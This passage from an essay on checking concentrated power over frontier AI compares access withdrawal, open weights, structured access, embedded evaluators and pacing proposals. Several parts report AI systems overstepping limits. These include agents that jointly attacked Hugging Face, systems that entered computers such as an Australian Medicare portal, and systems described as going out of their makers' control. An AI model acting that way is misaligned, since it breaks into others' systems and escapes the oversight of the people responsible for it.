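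These findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The work would then take 74% as long, making research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The true speedup could be smaller, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Experiments also need chips, so researchers may spend more of their time waiting for results.

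*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. According to the paper, the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. At first, AI contributes too little for this to matter much. Once it contributes about as much as all human researchers, total research effort starts to grow at roughly AI's rate.

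The weak point is the assumption that extra thinking produces proportionate progress. One reason to doubt it is Trammell's argument that researchers cannot divide their work perfectly. The paper itself predicts that fields dependent on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, will speed up less than mathematics or computer science. This unevenness could weaken the public check, because hacking and automated surveillance are mostly software and could improve quickly while court trials and elections take as long as ever.

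Better AI makes the next improvement faster, and small differences in the strength of this feedback loop have large effects on whether followers can keep up. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI will be doubling every month after about two and a half years, and even a diligent follower may end up hopelessly behind. If each doubling takes 10% more time instead, because the easy discoveries come first, the doubling time will have slowed to nearly eight months after just over three years, and the same lag will matter less every year.

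Anthropic's data is not yet enough to tell these futures apart, because its rating covers only one company over six months. So far there is reason to plan for the first case but no evidence that it has begun.

### Which access is easiest to end

People who already have good AI can also lose it. How easily depends on what they have:

| Kind of access | Who can end it | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
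| A company's AI service | The company, or a government that gives it an order, within hours | Nothing that still runs |
| Rented chips running an open-weight model | The cloud provider or its government | The model, which can run on another provider's chips |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody at a distance | The model, if the user can find hardware for it |
| Hardware of one's own | Police who come and take it, or whoever controls the electricity | Any copies of the weights stored elsewhere |

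An internet shutdown also cuts people off from the first two, but a model on a home computer keeps working. Somebody who has both the weights and the hardware is therefore the hardest to cut off. A government would have to send officers to each address, which is slow and requires the officers to cooperate.

The AI that is hardest to take away from people is usually the weakest, because only small models fit on a home computer. A campaigner may sensibly use the best commercial service for daily work and keep an open model in reserve.

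In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could end access to a commercial service. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check who its users were, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, Americans included.

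Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. The company objected that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people was disproportionate. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

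There is no evidence that anyone meant the order to silence critics. Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models stayed available, so people lost access only to the newest AI. But a single letter was enough to cut off that access for 18 days without a vote or a trial, and 18 days is long enough to cover the end of an election campaign.

### Disputes between owners

Companies also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to their users. In August 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers AI models from several developers. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The agreement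 with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership.

Cursor's users had done nothing wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that they would suffer most. The market research company IDC noted in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that developers could still have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts. IDC also observed that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive weapon, since OpenAI sells a rival programming tool.

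OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off in the end. On 12 November it extended the arrangement without setting a new deadline. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then called Grok Build, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use them. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

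If so, commercial interest protected the users, and so did a contract that gave them 76 days' notice. Anthropic's customers got no notice in June. A campaign group could not count on either protection, because losing one small account would cost OpenAI almost nothing.

People who download a model's weights avoid such disputes, but they need somewhere to download them from, and most use Hugging Face. Users had shared at least three million models there by September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face* (2026). If the deal closes, Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would also own the main site where people find models to run on them.

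In October, Justice Department officials were asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* (NDTV, 2026). The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to no action. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to other companies' models and chips, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it.

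Nvidia has a good reason to keep this promise, since people who run open models need chips. But it would be more vulnerable to pressure from the US government, which decides where it may export those chips. If Nvidia removed a model at the government's request, earlier downloads would still work and other sites could host the same files. But new users would have more trouble finding them, and developers might stop publishing weights that few people would see. The damage would happen much more slowly than in the Fable case, so people would have time to make copies.

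### How soon outsiders find out

The public can react only after it learns that something has happened. Several accidents in 2026, in which AI systems entered computers they were not supposed to or otherwise went wrong during tests, give some idea of how long this takes:

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
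| Entry into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 18 June | 10 September, when the Australian government received a report |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | September, when confirmation followed a press report |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days after it ended, before OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The other two delays were much longer. Australia's government waited 84 days. In that time, AI improves about 1.6-fold by METR's measure if it doubles every four months, and would improve almost sevenfold if it doubled every month.

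These were accidents, so they show only whether outsiders find out, not whether outsiders can then stop anyone. They probably overstate the chance that outsiders would discover deliberate abuse, because a company abusing its AI has far more to hide than one embarrassed by an accident. The table also omits accidents that never became public.

The difference between three days and several months suggests that misuse comes to light faster when outsiders can detect the harm themselves. Hugging Face could examine its own computers and had no reason to keep quiet. People whose messages a ministry reads have no comparable records to examine, and neither do the competitors of a company that uses a secret model to improve its next one. The public would have to rely on an employee to disclose such misuse, or on an inspector with the right to examine the ministry or company from inside.

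## What access needs from institutions, and the proposals to spread it

Access to AI helps more people find and prove abuses, but it doesn't give them the authority to stop those abuses. A newspaper that proves a ministry is reading everyone's messages can publish the proof, but only courts, legislatures, regulators or the ministry's superiors can order the ministry to stop.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains the gap with a distinction from legal theory between the freedom to use a technology however one likes and the power to set rules for how others use it. Publishing a model gives everyone the freedom but nobody the power. Shevlane also doubts that people in weak positions gain most from the freedom. When modern handcuffs became widely available, they helped police officers make arrests, because the law allows officers to use them. Similarly, an employee can't simply start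 using AI surveillance software on their boss.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set rules for the US government. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

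In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude suppliers it suspects of posing national security risks such as spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

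Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The department issued its formal designation in early March.

Lawfare explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin first issued a temporary order against the government and then, on 27 August, ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the department could choose another supplier, but that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

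On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but thought that this law did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part, because it concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions is not this kind of risk under the law.

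The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work, while the rest of the government may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

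### Who restrained whom

Anthropic restrained the department mainly through contract terms. It could not technically enforce its limits on military users or directly see how they used Claude, so the department could have broken the limits without the company knowing. Anthropic could still refuse to sign a new contract, but that deprived the department of only one supplier. Hegseth told the company in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Anthropic said in a March statement that the Pentagon had announced a deal with OpenAI within hours of the designation.

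The government had more power over the company. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the designation did not ruin it, and the company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). By August, the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. A company with a model the government wants has some protection that a newspaper or campaign group lacks.

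The two courts limited how the government could punish a company, though they disagreed about those limits. Neither decided whether the department may use AI to watch Americans. If Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, it will have protected a supplier's right to refuse, but the department can still buy AI for any lawful surveillance from another supplier.

Members of the public took part by filing briefs with the appeals court. They included 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their own names. They could do this because both sides had argued in public, and they didn't need AI to do it. Any influence they had fits the older argument for wide access, that informed people can notice an abuse and refuse to go along with it.

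The appeals ruling also makes it riskier for companies to follow Forethought's recommendation to build AI that refuses unlawful orders. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would stop the model from doing authorised work. A company that trained its model never to fire on the country's own citizens might give the department similar grounds to exclude it. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

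### A European law and an American promise

Unlike a contract, which binds only the supplier and customer who sign it, a law can bind every supplier and the government too. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, test the models itself, and require the companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

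The Act also limits some misuse by governments. It bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack. Stricter duties for high-risk AI, which includes many systems that police and courts use, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

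In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) claims that the dispute could not have happened the same way in Europe. But the AI Act would not have imposed Anthropic's two limits on a European army, because it exempts military, defence and national security uses. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it covers internal deployment poorly.

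Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026).

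The accord is meant to restrain companies, but nothing in those terms restrains the government. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. If Clayton also oversees the accord, he will be checking the companies while being responsible for intelligence agencies that could misuse their models.

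Promises can be put in place faster than binding powers. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and had to wait more than five years for its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Binding powers can also end up with people who misuse them. The Commerce Department's binding order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. European companies and citizens are safer from such an order if a court can review it quickly and the regulator has to give reasons.

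### Eight proposals

Four questions help compare the main proposals for spreading access or making it more effective. Does the proposal shorten the lag between the leaders' AI and everyone else's? Does it narrow the difference in compute? Would the access it provides survive an attempt to withdraw it? And does it reach people with the authority to act?

| Proposal | Shorter lag? | Smaller difference in compute? | Survives withdrawal? | Reaches people with authority? |
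|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes, while developers keep publishing | No | Yes, for models already downloaded | Not by itself |
| Frontier AI for legislatures, courts and journalists | Yes, for them | Only if it includes compute | Only if the executive does not control the contract | Yes, except for journalists |
| Shared and public compute | Hardly | A little | Only if the operator is independent | If it reserves time for them |
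| Structured access | Yes, for permitted uses | No | No | If the law requires it |
| Tiered access by capability | Yes, except for dangerous abilities | No | Only in tiers with open weights | If they qualify for the higher tiers |
| Buying from several providers | No | No | Yes, unless a government orders all of them to stop | No |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | No, but they can reveal it | No | Only if the law guarantees entry | If they can report to a regulator |
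| Protection for whistleblowers | No, but it can reveal it | No | Yes, if it is in law | If there is a body to report to |

### Open weights and the letter of July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asks American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. It argues that open models increase competition, let customers keep control of their data, and allow many people to find and fix flaws. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

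Most of the letter is about business, such as factories, hospitals and farms using AI. It does not discuss misuse by governments. One signatory, Palantir, sells software to armies and police forces and could use open models in products for them, which is another case of Shevlane's handcuffs problem.

Critics also object that open weights give the public a finished model, while the developer keeps the data centre, the staff and the ability to train the next one. The letter partly answers this by calling on policymakers to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared data, tools and tests. But it doesn't specify amounts, and the companies that already own most of the hardware could keep expanding faster.

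Shevlane raises a different objection. Some people call AI democratic if many people can use it, and others only if its users can decide together how it is used. Publishing the weights achieves the first but undermines the second, because a group that agrees on a rule can't enforce it on everyone who has a copy. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and considers those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants the US to keep powerful chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and proposes testing each model before release to find out.

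Amodei's main fear is an authoritarian government with better AI than anyone else, which is top-down misuse. Keeping chips from such a government could limit such misuse directly, which wide access cannot do. But Chinese companies make the strongest open models, and Amodei says distillation brings them within months of the American frontier. If his first two measures worked, people everywhere would probably wait longer for good open models, including those who want to hold the American government to account.

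### What the signatories stand to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Many smaller signatories build products on free models and would otherwise pay a closed developer. A ban would cost all of them money. Anthropic, by contrast, sells access to closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that such companies benefit when policymakers look harder at open ones. Amodei denies that he wants to protect his business from competition (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). His critics have interests too. Kai-Fu Lee, who called the list of non-signatories far more interesting than the list of signatories, founded a company that makes open models, as The Next Web points out.

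OpenAI sells closed models and has released open ones. On 22 July Axios described it as united with Anthropic in warning Washington about powerful open models. According to Fortune (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the next day that "having more models is a good thing", though he did not directly oppose a ban. Soon afterwards the company signed the letter. These positions do not necessarily contradict each other, because a company can worry about the most dangerous open models and still oppose a ban on all of them.

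These interests are a reason to rely on evidence the companies did not produce, such as AISI's and CAISI's measurements of the lag, but they do not show that any of the claims is wrong.

### Structured access and its gatekeepers

Under structured access, people use a model without receiving a copy of it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, watches for violations, and prevents users from altering the model to get around the rules. It can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

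Shevlane acknowledges the criticism that this centralises power in the hands of developers, who may decide badly, answer to nobody, or favour their own sales. To hold developers accountable, he suggests that governments or independent bodies could set standards for who gets which abilities, and could require developers to let outside researchers examine their models. He also suggests a central organisation that would host many developers' models and decide on access to them consistently, though this would limit each developer's power by concentrating control in one larger body.

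He suggests that structured access could deny AI to governments that want it for repression. The Pentagon dispute gives reason to doubt this. Anthropic's ordinary version of Claude can detect some harmful activity and intervene. The version for national security users only records a risk score for each request, which Anthropic cannot see. The company therefore had far less control over its most powerful customer than over a member of the public, and a customer of that size can demand such terms.

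A government can also decide who gets access. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated actors.

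Tiered access by capability is a narrower restriction that keeps most of a model open to everyone and requires approval only for its dangerous abilities. Restricting hazardous biology does little to weaken public oversight, but restricting hacking tools weakens it more, because examining a ministry's spyware takes the same skills. The rules for approval also need to be fair. If a security agency qualifies automatically and a group that investigates spyware has to wait six months, the system will widen the gap between them. An independent body that publishes its reasons and hears appeals would be a better judge of who qualifies than the developer or the agency.

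### AI for those who check the government

Rose Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have frontier AI, so that the executive isn't alone in having it. Her interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi, lists this among the measures Hadshar favours because they would help in several scenarios. Others are public tools for checking facts and making forecasts, more openness about what companies and governments can do and what deals they make, and wider access to compute.

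Hadshar's reason is that existing checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and she doubts they will carry over to AI by themselves. She also thinks some small groups, such as supreme court judges and journalists, may matter more as checks than the public as a whole. A parliamentary committee with good AI could compare a ministry's budget with thousands of its contracts and question the minister about the differences the same week. Unlike a newspaper, it could also cut the budget if the answers were bad.

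The people with authority may choose not to use it. A parliament controlled by the ruler's party will not investigate him, however good its AI is. Judges who use AI to analyse cases would also depend on whoever built it. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, elections still take place on schedule, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help to choose the candidates. A court or legislature should therefore have access to models from different developers and employ staff who can test them.

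Congress also needs its own AI contract. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, announced an agreement to supply Anthropic's Claude to all three branches. Six months later the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Because the GSA is part of the executive branch, he could interfere with a supply meant partly for Congress and the courts, which check his power. Congress would be much harder to cut off if it paid for AI from its own budget and kept an open-weight model on its own machines.

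### Public compute and several suppliers

Hadshar's proposal for wider access to compute is one of the few that would address the difference in hardware. Renting 10,000 H100-equivalents for universities, newsrooms and small companies would cost a government at most $500 million a year, at the price Anthropic agreed to pay for Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre. That would be enough chips to give 1,250 newsrooms eight each. But Anthropic had about 119 times as much compute at the end of 2025, and matching that would cost around $60 billion a year.

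Public compute would help much more with investigations than in contests won by whoever has the most computing power. But a government that provides the chips can take them back and use them for surveillance. A university or independent foundation should run a public computing centre, ideally with several sites and funding guaranteed for years, and users should keep their own copies of the models.

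Buying from several providers is cheaper and needs no new institution. Suppose each of five AI companies has a 10% chance of closing a newsroom's account this year. If they decide independently, the chance that the newsroom loses all five accounts is one in 100,000. Using several providers gives no protection against a government that orders all of them to close the accounts.

Competition among suppliers helps governments too. Suppose each of the five independently has an 80% chance of refusing an abusive contract. The chance that all five refuse is only 33%, so the ministry would probably find a willing supplier. With one company in the market, the chance of refusal would be 80%, but everyone would depend on that company. Having many suppliers protects users from losing access but makes it harder for any one supplier to restrain a bad customer. The law has to restrain such customers, because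 it can set the same limit for all suppliers.

Hadshar is sceptical of merging frontier development into one national project like the Manhattan Project, and worries about international bodies that would do the same. She prefers a model based on Intelsat, the organisation countries set up to run communications satellites. Under this model, an international body would govern AI and buy it from several competing developers. Countries could then set common limits without trusting a single laboratory, though they would still have to agree on who controls the body.

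### Outsiders inside, and insiders who speak

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could find out how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, which nobody outside can do. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of what else they could find. In August METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, details that Hugging Face could hardly have learned from its own computers.

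An evaluator who finds something wrong can't order the company to stop. If the company chose the evaluators, it may also end their access or limit what they publish. Companies' commitments to give evaluators access are voluntary, so they are most likely to fail when a company has something serious to hide. A law could let a regulator choose the evaluators and require reports from them. Even then, evaluators at Anthropic would learn little about how the Pentagon uses Claude, because Anthropic can't see this either. Someone with authority would have to inspect the Pentagon as well.

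Employees already see what happens inside AI companies. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that without effective government oversight they were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public", but that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking (The Hill). They asked companies not to retaliate against people who raise concerns, to support anonymous reporting to regulators and the public, and to allow open criticism and stop using agreements that forbid it (Engadget). The EU's whistleblower law now protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but many harmful uses of AI don't breach the Act.

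Whistleblower protection works best while companies still employ many people. If a plan needs 100 people and legal protection doubles each person's chance of revealing it from 1% to 2%, the probability that it stays secret falls from 37% to 13%. But if automation has reduced the group to ten, that probability falls only from 90% to 82%.

Embedded evaluators could make up for some of the missing employees. If three evaluators joined the group of ten, each with an independent 50% chance of noticing and reporting the plan, the probability that it stays secret would fall from 90% to 11%. They would be especially useful because the plotters did not pick them. But this estimate depends on the evaluators being able to see the relevant work, which a determined company would try to prevent.

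### Slowing the leaders instead

On 28 July, four days after the date on the open-weights letter, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter's central request, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

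The signatories fear that AI could advance AI research faster than people can understand or control the results. They say that competition stops companies and countries from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, who has long favoured rapid progress, said after the Hugging Face attack that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

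This approach would slow the leaders rather than equip everyone else, but it could also help the public check them. If the leaders' AI improved more slowly, a public that was a few months behind would face a smaller gap in capability, and nobody would have to publish a model. Courts, newspapers and legislatures would also have more time to respond to each advance.

Pacing could equally protect the leaders' position. An agreement that limited every developer's growth by the same percentage would preserve the existing ranking, and one that required expensive approval would keep small developers out. The signatories' employers would gain from this, though they would also give up some of the profits of moving faster. The effect would depend largely on whether the rules limited leaders' internal use of unreleased models and whether followers could keep catching up in the meantime.

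Whoever enforced the pace of AI development would have the power to halt every leading laboratory, and would need as much oversight as the laboratories do. A government might slow its rivals while secretly exempting its own military. Other countries would want their own inspectors, who could check data centres and publish their findings.

In September, the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws, which they called the strongest in the US, wrote to the leading developers about AI systems that had gone out of their makers' control (New York State Assembly, 2026). They argued that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The legislators had more authority than almost any journalist or campaigner, but they could only ask the developers to work together, because no state can set the pace for companies across the country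 and abroad.
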